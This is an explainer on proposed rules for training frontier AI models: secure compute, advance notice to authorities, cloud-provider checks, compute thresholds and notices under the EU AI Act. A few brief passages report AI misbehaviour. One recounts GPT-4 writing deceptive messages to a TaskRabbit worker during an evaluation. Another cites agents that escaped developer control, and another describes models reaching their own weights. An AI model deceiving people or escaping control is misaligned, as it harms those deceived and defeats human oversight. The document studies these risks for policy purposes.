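# Secure Infrastructure and Advance Notification Rules for Training Frontier AI Models, and Their Enforcement Through Cloud Providers

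## What the rules would require and why they would apply during training

Rules on training frontier AI are legal duties that apply while a company is building a very capable AI system, before it sells or releases it. Proposals differ in detail but consist mainly of three duties. The company must train the system on computers secured against thieves and against misbehaviour by the system itself. It must tell a public authority before it starts training. If it rents the computers, the cloud provider must help check that it has done both.

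Little of this is legally binding in the United States so far. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that US policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, and that Congress had passed no federal AI law. California, New York and Illinois have gone further. Their laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anyone drafting the three duties today therefore works largely from proposals, lapsed orders and company practice.

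### The parts of a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A computer finds the weights by adjusting them a little at a time as it works through enormous quantities of data. That job, or a linked series of such jobs, is called a training run. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief would want to steal them.

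A model's developer usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a broad dataset. Later, fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes such later stages as needing far less computation than pre-training. Its examples come from the generation of GPT-4, so drafters should not assume that the ratio still holds. Reinforcement learning tasks can also involve running code or using software tools, so a model may be acting on computer systems long before its training is finished.

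A training run's compute is the amount of calculation that goes into it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), then corresponds to the car's speed. A run's compute equals the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. The totals are so large that laws and papers write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP, sometimes printed as 1e26, is a one followed by 26 zeros.

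Developers train frontier models on AI chips, specialised processors for data centres, and link thousands of them by fast networks into a cluster that can work on a single training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Using a trained model, known as inference, takes very little compute per answer, but answering hundreds of millions of users can take more compute in total than the training run.

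Clusters are expensive, so many developers rent them. The cloud provider owns the chips and the customer decides what to run on them, an arrangement that US rules call Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes cut off those who break the rules. They compare providers to airlines, which already check passengers' identities and refuse boarding on a government's behalf. The comparison fits less well where a developer owns its data centres or has an exclusive partnership with one provider, as several leading developers did in 2024. Heim and colleagues would also cover in-house computing, so that companies could not avoid the rules by calling their own use internal, though it is unclear whether a company can credibly check on itself.

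### Why a rule on release can come too late

Product law usually applies only after a product reaches the market, but some of the harm from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can happen before then.

Theft is the clearest reason for applying rules during training, because thieves can take a model before its developer deploys it, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They report that the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to use, so far more people could misuse a stolen model than could have built one. A rule on release does little to restrain a thief, because a single copy runs on relatively few chips and is therefore hard to find. Sastry and colleagues add that the thief may be a criminal group or a foreign state that legal penalties barely affect. The best-known leak of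 those years involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared only with researchers who applied. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. The leak is evidence of how fast weights spread, but not of how easily someone could steal them from a training cluster, because it was a breach of terms after a limited release and not a break-in.

A developer can also use a model inside the company without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that a company like Anthropic can connect to its private code and infrastructure to speed up its own software development. The paper examines frontier AI rules that legislators enacted or proposed in 2025 and finds that they inherit from product law the assumption that duties begin when a product enters the market. Sastry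 and colleagues think internal use may be more dangerous than external use, because a model inside the company could more easily reach private code and data, including its own weights. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require firms to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models.

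*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists the model itself among the threats that a developer's security must cover, alongside insiders and outside attackers. Even tests can affect people outside the lab. When the Alignment Research Center evaluated GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. That case was mild and supervised, but by October 2026 CNA was referring to security incidents in which AI agents, programs that act without constant human supervision, had escaped their developers' control.

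These arguments support different duties. Theft and escape are reasons to secure the computers during training, while internal use is mostly a reason to keep an authority informed. None of them alone shows that an authority should be able to refuse a training run. Justifying that power requires something like the argument in *The Closing Window* (2026) that containing a catastrophically dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult once it exists, and that never training it would cost far less. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone can recognise such a model in advance, and the evidence on that is mixed. Shevlane and colleagues concede that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from smaller models unreliable.

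Rules on release are still needed even if regulators act early, because users keep finding new abilities in models after release. Sastry and colleagues expect any serious regime to regulate deployment as well. Several current American drafts focus on release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes negotiators who want a duty of care for AI firms and a government power to block unsafe models. CNA reports that Anthropic is circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only once the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than US$1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

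### Why computing power is the handle

An authority that wants to act on a training run must first know that the run is coming. It could try to follow the researchers, the data or the algorithms, but data and algorithms copy at almost no cost and expertise is hard to measure. Chips are easier. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons:

- Large clusters are visible, because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power.
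- Whoever holds the chips can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging them.
- Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed.
- Very few companies make them. At the time of writing one firm, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produced.

Large runs also take planning, which makes advance notice workable. A developer has to secure the chips and settle the size of the model and the dataset before it begins, so it can estimate the compute beforehand, and others can check the figure afterwards. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of computing hardware. A company that has to order hardware so far ahead would know about a large run well before it started.

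Monitoring training is also less intrusive than monitoring use. *Beyond Training* (2026), which considers extending cloud providers' duties to the running of models, observes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

Compute has weaknesses as a basis for regulation. Regulators can see a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing, and developers might one day spread a run over many smaller sites. Some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* also cites research finding that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about a sixteenth of that in three years. The article therefore treats high compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as proof that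 a model is dangerous.

### Where the idea came from

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 set out most of the reasoning. They predate the laws and incidents of 2025 and 2026, but later drafts still borrow from them.

The idea of responsible training comes from Shevlane and colleagues. Before a frontier run, the developer tests weaker models, forecasts what the larger one will be able to do, and writes a training risk assessment. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are bad enough, it should delay or pause the run, then find the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. They also advise developers to line up other work for chips left idle by a delay or pause, and to avoid promising investors a launch date. Nearly all of this is advice to companies. The only exception is a sentence suggesting that, in a mature regime, a risky run could need approval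 from an outside auditor or regulator.

Anderljung and colleagues set out options for making the advice law. One was a licence to develop frontier models, which could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they cited US rules that require a special certificate for experimental aircraft, even for test flights, and government registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it could overburden developers of the systems that existed in 2023.

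Sastry and colleagues suggested that one way for an authority to find out about training runs is to require both developers and cloud providers to report large-scale compute use. The authority could then compare the two accounts. When Sastry and colleagues were writing, Executive Order 14110 already required developers to notify the US government before a frontier training run. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

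Many of these authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so they knew firsthand how training works. The rules would bind their employers, which were also among the companies that could most easily afford to comply.

### Four strengths of rule

Debates about "regulating training" often run together four rules that differ a good deal in what they demand.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the authority can do before the run |
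|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing; it shares what it chooses | Ask |
| Notification | Report the planned run before it starts | Read the notice and prepare, but not refuse |
| Security condition | Meet a set standard of protection | Inspect the protection, without judging whether the run is wise |
| Prior approval | Apply, then wait for consent | Refuse, delay or attach terms |

These rules are easy to confuse because one law can contain several of them. The development licence of Anderljung and colleagues makes security a condition of prior approval. A legislature could instead impose the same security standard and let developers start as soon as they meet it. A drafter can also turn a notification duty into prior approval without intending to, by adding a long waiting period and a right to object.

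Voluntary disclosure is the easiest to obtain and to abandon. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that even contracts, which are firmer than pledges, bind only those who sign them, and that a laboratory facing a stop on years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. At the other end is prior approval, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models on the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. A developer would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to release, before development began. The regime in *The Closing Window* is stricter than all four because it prohibits any training run above a set amount of compute, and developers cannot apply for permission.

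Supporters of rules that apply during training want authorities to learn of risks early enough to pause a training run or tighten the security around it. Opponents fear that the rules would cause delays, lead to leaks of sensitive information, and entrench the large firms best able to pay for compliance.

Those fears apply to different rules. Simple notification should delay almost nobody, but it creates a file on the most advanced projects in the country. Sastry and colleagues, who are sympathetic to reporting, warn that commercial and foreign spies would find such a file uniquely attractive. A security condition requires a much smaller file but costs far more, and *Who Can Say No?* observes that the largest laboratories absorb the fixed costs of oversight most easily. All three objections apply to prior approval, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves list concentrated power and industry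 capture of the regulator among the risks of the regime they describe.

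## Deciding which training runs are covered

Rules this demanding suit only a few training runs, so they need a test that separates those runs from the many smaller ones and that developers can apply before training starts. Most laws and proposals use the amount of training compute, which a developer can estimate in two ways.

### Two ways to estimate compute

Both methods appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers.

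The first method starts from the design of the model. For a large language model that uses all of its parameters (another name for its weights) at every step, the estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model processes. The six is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token during training. It does one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how the weights should change.

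Take an invented developer that plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This example assumes that the model uses all of its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should then include only these active parameters. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the training run would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the finished model would take up just as much storage.

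The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in theory. For Nvidia's H100, the Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose the developer rents 50,000 H100s from a cloud provider and achieves 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and finishes the run in six million seconds, or about 69 days. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 6 and 10²⁶ on day 58.

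An authority can use one method to check the other, but the check is unreliable if the utilisation figure is wrong. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. Applying that figure to the same chips and 69 days would give 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a quarter too high. Developers also sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. These repeats keep the chips busy, but the Commission does not require developers to count them.

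The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, which is good enough for a run far from the legal line. Near a line of 10²⁶, however, a run with an estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁶ could belong on either side, and the example run falls in that range. A drafter could avoid arguments about utilisation by covering every run whose estimate is within 30% of the line. Dishonest reporting is a harder problem than honest error. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical means of checking that developers report compute accurately, or that they report every run.

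### Tests a drafter can use

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. American texts have mostly chosen 10²⁶. Other tests look at the cost of the run, the developer's revenue, the speed of the cluster or the abilities of the model. They give different answers for the example run:

| Test | Line and origin | Result for the example run |
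|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10²⁵ FLOP; EU AI Act | Above the line from day 6, and 12 times over it at the end |
| Total compute | 10²⁶ operations; California's SB 53 (2025) and the revoked Executive Order 14110 | Above the line from day 58, and 20% over it at the end |
| Training cost | US$100 million; California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above the line if an H100 costs more than US$1.20 an hour |
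| Developer's revenue | US$500 million a year; SB 53, for its fuller set of duties | Depends on who the developer is |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second; a BIS proposal of 2024 | Below the line |
| Capability | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models; EU AI Act | Unknown until someone tests the model |

The duty has to depend on the run's planned total compute, whichever threshold a drafter picks. If it began only when the compute used reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the example developer would have no duties until the run was five-sixths finished. A single threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. The example developer could end the run on day 57, at about 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and lose less than a fifth of the planned training.

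A cost test is easy for legislators to understand, and companies already keep accounts. The example run uses about 83 million chip-hours, so it would cost about US$167 million at an assumed price of US$2 per chip-hour. But cloud providers give large customers discounts, and a developer that owns its chips must decide how much of their purchase price to assign to each run. As chips improve, US$100 million buys more compute every year, so a threshold fixed at that amount exempts increasingly large runs.

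Revenue is a guide to which developers can afford to comply, but not much of a guide to the run itself. A new company could pay for the example run with investors' money before it had sold anything. SB 53 sensibly uses revenue as a second condition. A developer must first pass the compute threshold, and the fuller duties then apply only to large companies. A drafter mainly worried about theft might leave out the revenue condition, since the weights are worth as much to a thief whatever the developer's revenue.

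The cluster test fails on the example. BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed two reporting triggers (Federal Register, 2024). One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was acquiring or possessing a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order had set the link-speed threshold at 100 gigabits per second, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

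At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 50,000 H100s reach 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, half the reporting threshold. That is the usual speed for an H100, which assumes 16-bit numbers, but BIS did not specify which numerical precision to use. The chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which would bring the cluster to about 9.9 × 10¹⁹, still just below the threshold. On either reading, its owner would have had nothing to report, even though the cluster can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days. The developer would still have had to report the run, but the authority would have had no report from the provider to compare with the developer's, a check that Sastry and colleagues suggested.

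To make the two triggers match, a drafter has to decide how long a run might reasonably last. If the rule should reach any cluster able to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, the line belongs at about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or some 32,000 H100s. The text should also name the number format. (A separate test in US rules for cloud providers uses a different unit, total processing performance.)

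A capability threshold would come closest to what legislators worry about, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure, and capability is the clearest example. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger because they can miss unknown risks, but would use their results to adjust the compute threshold over time.

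The EU combines a compute threshold with an assessment of the model itself. A model above the threshold is presumed to be covered, but its developer can rebut this by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for example with forecasts of its test scores. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. This arrangement is sound for any compute test because officials can exempt models that the threshold wrongly covers and add those it misses.

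A drafter should be more careful about copying the EU's other conditions. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, although the Commission counts some internal uses as placement, such as processes essential to a service for customers. A model used only as a research tool could be exempt. The BIS proposal's reporting trigger covered any AI training run above its threshold. That would have included a large enough weather model, whereas the Commission treats a model that can only forecast weather as outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

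### What to include in the total

The estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the main pre-training run. A developer also runs experiments, generates data and trains the model further, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for which of these to include in the total. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run. The EU uses a cumulative total, which the European Commission says should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

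Cumulative counting matters most when a developer splits training into separate jobs. Suppose the example developer trains the model to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saves the weights and starts a second job from them a week later. Under the Commission's approach, the first job's compute counts toward the model's total, as it does when a developer merges the weights of several models. The BIS proposal referred to a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and had no rule for adding up linked jobs, so a developer could have argued that neither job was covered.

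**Reinforcement learning** belongs in the total because it changes the weights, and the BIS definition of training included one form of it by name. It is uncertain whether the compute used to generate the model's many attempts at each task also counts. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention these attempts, but its general rule seems to cover them. A drafter should mention them explicitly, because developers could otherwise leave out a large part of the compute. If reinforcement learning added 20% to the example run, the total would rise to 1.44 × 10²⁶.

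**Synthetic data.** Developers often train one model on text that another has written. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, because the computer does not have to work out changes to the weights. If the example developer used a 500-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens, that would take 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would count all of this compute even if the developer kept only the best tenth of the text, since the developer needed the rest to choose from. It would not count compute used to produce data that anyone can access, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Oddly, this means a developer can reduce its total by publishing the data.

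**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the example model generates 5 trillion tokens and a student with 50 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the tokens takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 1.5 × 10²⁴, so the total of 6.5 × 10²⁴ is below even the EU line. Yet the student may have acquired much of what its parent learned from a run nearly 20 times larger. If the same company made both, the Commission might treat the student as a later stage of the original model, since it defines a model's lifecycle broadly. A drafter would need a separate rule for a student trained by another company.

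**Failed runs and tests.** The Commission excludes experiments that taught the developer's staff something but contributed nothing directly to the model. It also excludes safety evaluations, so developers do not have to choose between testing a model and staying below a threshold. Excluding failed experiments is reasonable when judging what a finished model can do, but it suits a security rule less well, because a thief could steal the weights of an abandoned run. The developer also has to secure the cluster before anyone knows which runs will fail.

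**Changes to someone else's model.** A company that adapts an existing model may use a tiny fraction of the original compute. A law that added the original total to every later change would cover a hobbyist who adjusted a large model's published weights on a home computer. The Commission avoids this with a one-third rule, under which a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

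For the example model, the cutoff is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 23 days on the same cluster. If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or under two days on the cluster. Not having the figure therefore makes the company's cutoff twelve times lower, so a drafter should require the original developer to disclose it. SB 1047 had a simpler rule, a fixed cutoff of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model.

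The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It expected few modifications to cross the threshold in 2025. However, *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which many improvements made after pre-training used little compute but raised capabilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a 20-fold increase. A company could therefore change a model a great deal while staying far below the one-third threshold. The threshold works for dividing up paperwork, but an authority should not rely on it to find dangerous modifications.

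### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

Counting compute is worthwhile only if it helps indicate how dangerous a model is. The argument that it does rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes. As developers add compute, together with suitable amounts of data and parameters, errors fall smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, though less predictably. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the most detailed defence of these rules, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

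Some researchers think such jumps are partly an illusion. An exam that gives no marks for a nearly correct answer will show a sudden improvement even if the model has been getting steadily closer. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The reply seems right for regulation, but it weakens the case for compute in one respect. If useful and dangerous abilities can arrive suddenly, an authority cannot tell from a compute figure which ones a particular run will produce.

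A compute threshold also places little burden on most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Universities and small firms could not afford runs above the threshold, so they would not have to prove that their models are harmless.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She thought the thresholds at the time were short-sighted and likely to fail.

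Better algorithms are one reason for the uncertainty, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute, and those models can fall below a fixed threshold. The usual response is to revise the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that the first model with a new ability will probably still come from a very large run. Overseeing that run gives developers and governments time to prepare defences before models trained with less compute gain the same ability. This argument is persuasive if they do prepare, but a compute rule cannot ensure that.

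Compute that a model uses after training is a harder problem. A developer can train a smaller model and then use more compute to run it, improving its performance by letting it reason for longer or by asking it the same question many times and choosing the best answer. The example developer that stopped on day 57 could put the chips it had saved to this use. *Beyond Training* compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches duties to compute used in this way. It still describes training thresholds as useful for initial screening, and leaves what happens afterwards to other rules. That division is sensible, but it means that a low training total does not show that a model is safe.

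The third problem is that compute thresholds can miss dangerous specialised models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including known chemical warfare agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less compute than frontier language models. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. But in some fields, useful models are so small that no workable threshold would cover them.

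These objections are mostly about dangerous models that a threshold would miss. They matter less for a notification duty, because covering a harmless run only adds a little paperwork and other laws can deal with the small models. They matter much more for prior approval, because even supporters of thresholds call the relationship between a run's size and the model's danger imprecise. A government that wanted to refuse permission would therefore need evidence about that particular model beyond the size of the run.

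### How many models pass each line, and who should move it

The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP when only a few models had reached it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count above 30 in May. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the report took it second-hand from the research group Epoch AI and marked the evidence as weak.

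The higher threshold had little effect at first. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reported no known model above 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of writing. That has probably changed. The same article puts GPT-4 at about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP and reports that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that pace continued after GPT-4's release in early 2023, the largest runs of late 2026 would use several times 10²⁷ FLOP. Shortages of chips, money or data could have slowed that growth. If the extrapolation is roughly right, the example run is large but some way behind the frontier.

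As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms also make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. A legislature therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before choosing a number. If the purpose is to watch whichever models are most advanced, the threshold should rise with them, whereas a threshold aimed at a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. The EU's legal standard is of the first kind, because it refers to the most advanced models and the Commission does not treat it as a fixed level of capability.

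A drafter can serve both aims by setting more than one compute threshold. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposal described in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of higher-compute models to obtain a permit. For the duties considered here, it would make sense to require a short notice at a lower threshold and reserve expensive security for a higher one.

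Legislatures are too slow to adjust these numbers themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting regulators revise them quickly. In the EU, the AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and in the US, Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce the same task. Regulators given this power may still not use it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

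The statute should state the purpose of the threshold, and a technical agency should set the number. The agency should have to publish a decision on the number, with reasons, at least once a year. Developers also need some protection against sudden changes. A developer that has already rented 50,000 chips for 69 days can submit an extra form at short notice, but cannot rebuild the data centre while a run is in progress. A lower threshold for notification could therefore take effect within weeks, while a lower threshold for security should apply only to runs that begin after a fixed date.

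## Writing the notification duty

After defining which training runs a law covers, its drafter has to decide when developers must give notice, what the notice contains, who receives it and what the recipient may do next. Two legal texts answer these questions in detail: an American reporting scheme that President Biden ordered in 2023, which never became a permanent rule, and Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, which is in force. The United States has no federal equivalent today. Tam reported in *United States* in November 2026 that the mandatory bills before Congress had not yet become law.

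### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly report

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was the order's term for a large general-purpose model that is good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be made so. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
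- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired a large enough cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to check that American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore had to explain in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment would need AI models, that they could not use unreliable or easily hacked ones, and that the government thus needed to know who was building the models and how. Public safety came in mainly through this argument. A legislature writing a new statute can state directly that it wants warning of dangerous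 training runs.

In January 2024 BIS sent a single mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed quarterly reporting. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a covered training run or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop.

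The questions had to cover the subjects in the executive order, but BIS could add any others. This flexibility helps an agency that does not yet know what to ask, but companies cannot tell in advance how much they will have to disclose. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies reported, the most that BIS expected at the time, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter.

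### What became of the American proposal

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finished the rule. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the regulations on industrial surveys. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 702*, a 2026 copy of those regulations, ends at section 702.6.

No company has to file anything under the proposed rule, but BIS seems never to have formally withdrawn it, and some compliance guides still describe it as pending. The Commerce Department's regulatory agendas, which list only what the agency may do, are consistent with that description. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the spring 2025 agenda listed the rule at the "final rule stage". The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also summarised a 2025 Commerce agenda and did not include the AI rule among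 the rulemakings it listed as withdrawn.

The order is no longer in force, but the legal authority behind the proposal is. The Bureau of Industry and Security still cites the Defense Production Act when it tells companies they must answer its industrial surveys. In 2025 it also sought to extend the general paperwork clearance it had planned to use for AI reporting, according to its notice *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. A future administration could probably send AI developers another survey without waiting for Congress, but the one after it could just as easily stop. That is the best reason to put the duty in a statute.

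### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The EU's notification period starts when a model meets the condition for systemic risk or its developer knows that it will. The developer must then notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026. Since the law presumes that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP meets the condition, most developers can work out before training whether theirs will.

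Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run starts, and notify if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under the threshold, the developer must track its compute and notify if it later expects to go over. The Act's reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers plan such runs well ahead.

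Under this rule, notice can come after training starts. A developer that finished its estimate the day before a run could notify the Commission in the second week of training and still meet the deadline. A drafter who wants notice before every run must say so, and should tie the deadline to an event whose date someone else can check. "When it becomes known" depends on what the developer's staff knew, whereas signing a contract for chips leaves a record, as does an internal decision to reserve chips the developer already owns.

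An EU notice has to contain very little information. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Under the guidelines, that means in particular a compute figure to two significant figures and a description of how the developer arrived at it. The example developer could comply with little more than "1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP" and a paragraph of explanation, without giving the site, the dates or the protection around the cluster. The Commission can ask for technical documentation later, and classification as a systemic-risk model brings separate duties to assess risks and secure the model, so the notice mainly serves to put the model in the right legal class.

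A developer may argue in its notice that the model does not belong in that class, but must comply with the duties while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify again. But Article 52 contains no general duty to update a notice.

There is little evidence of how well these rules work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission could enforce the duties with fines only from 2 August 2026, and that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither the list nor a count of notices. More than 30 models may have crossed the threshold, but some are old enough to have the later deadline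 and others may not be on sale in Europe, so outsiders cannot tell how many notices the Commission should have received.

As a result, an American developer that plans to sell its model in Europe has to notify the European Commission about a training run in Ohio, but does not have to notify the US government.

### A specimen notice

The EU notice is too short for an authority that wants to protect a run, and the BIS questions had no fixed limit. The sample notice below falls between the two. In it, the example developer settles its plan and signs for the chips on 1 February 2027, and starts training on 3 May.

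| Item | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and parent company; who will own the weights and who will hold copies |
| Location | One rented data centre in Ohio; name of the cloud provider |
| Planned compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, calculated from the model's design and checked against 50,000 H100s running for 69 days at 40% utilisation |
| Dates | Start on 3 May 2027; finish on about 11 July |
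| Security level | SL3, which an outside assessor confirmed in January 2027 |
| Expected capabilities | Forecast range of scores on named tests of programming, biology and hacking, and the smaller models behind each forecast |
| Planned tests | On smaller models before the start; on the model itself at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about 6 June) and at the end |
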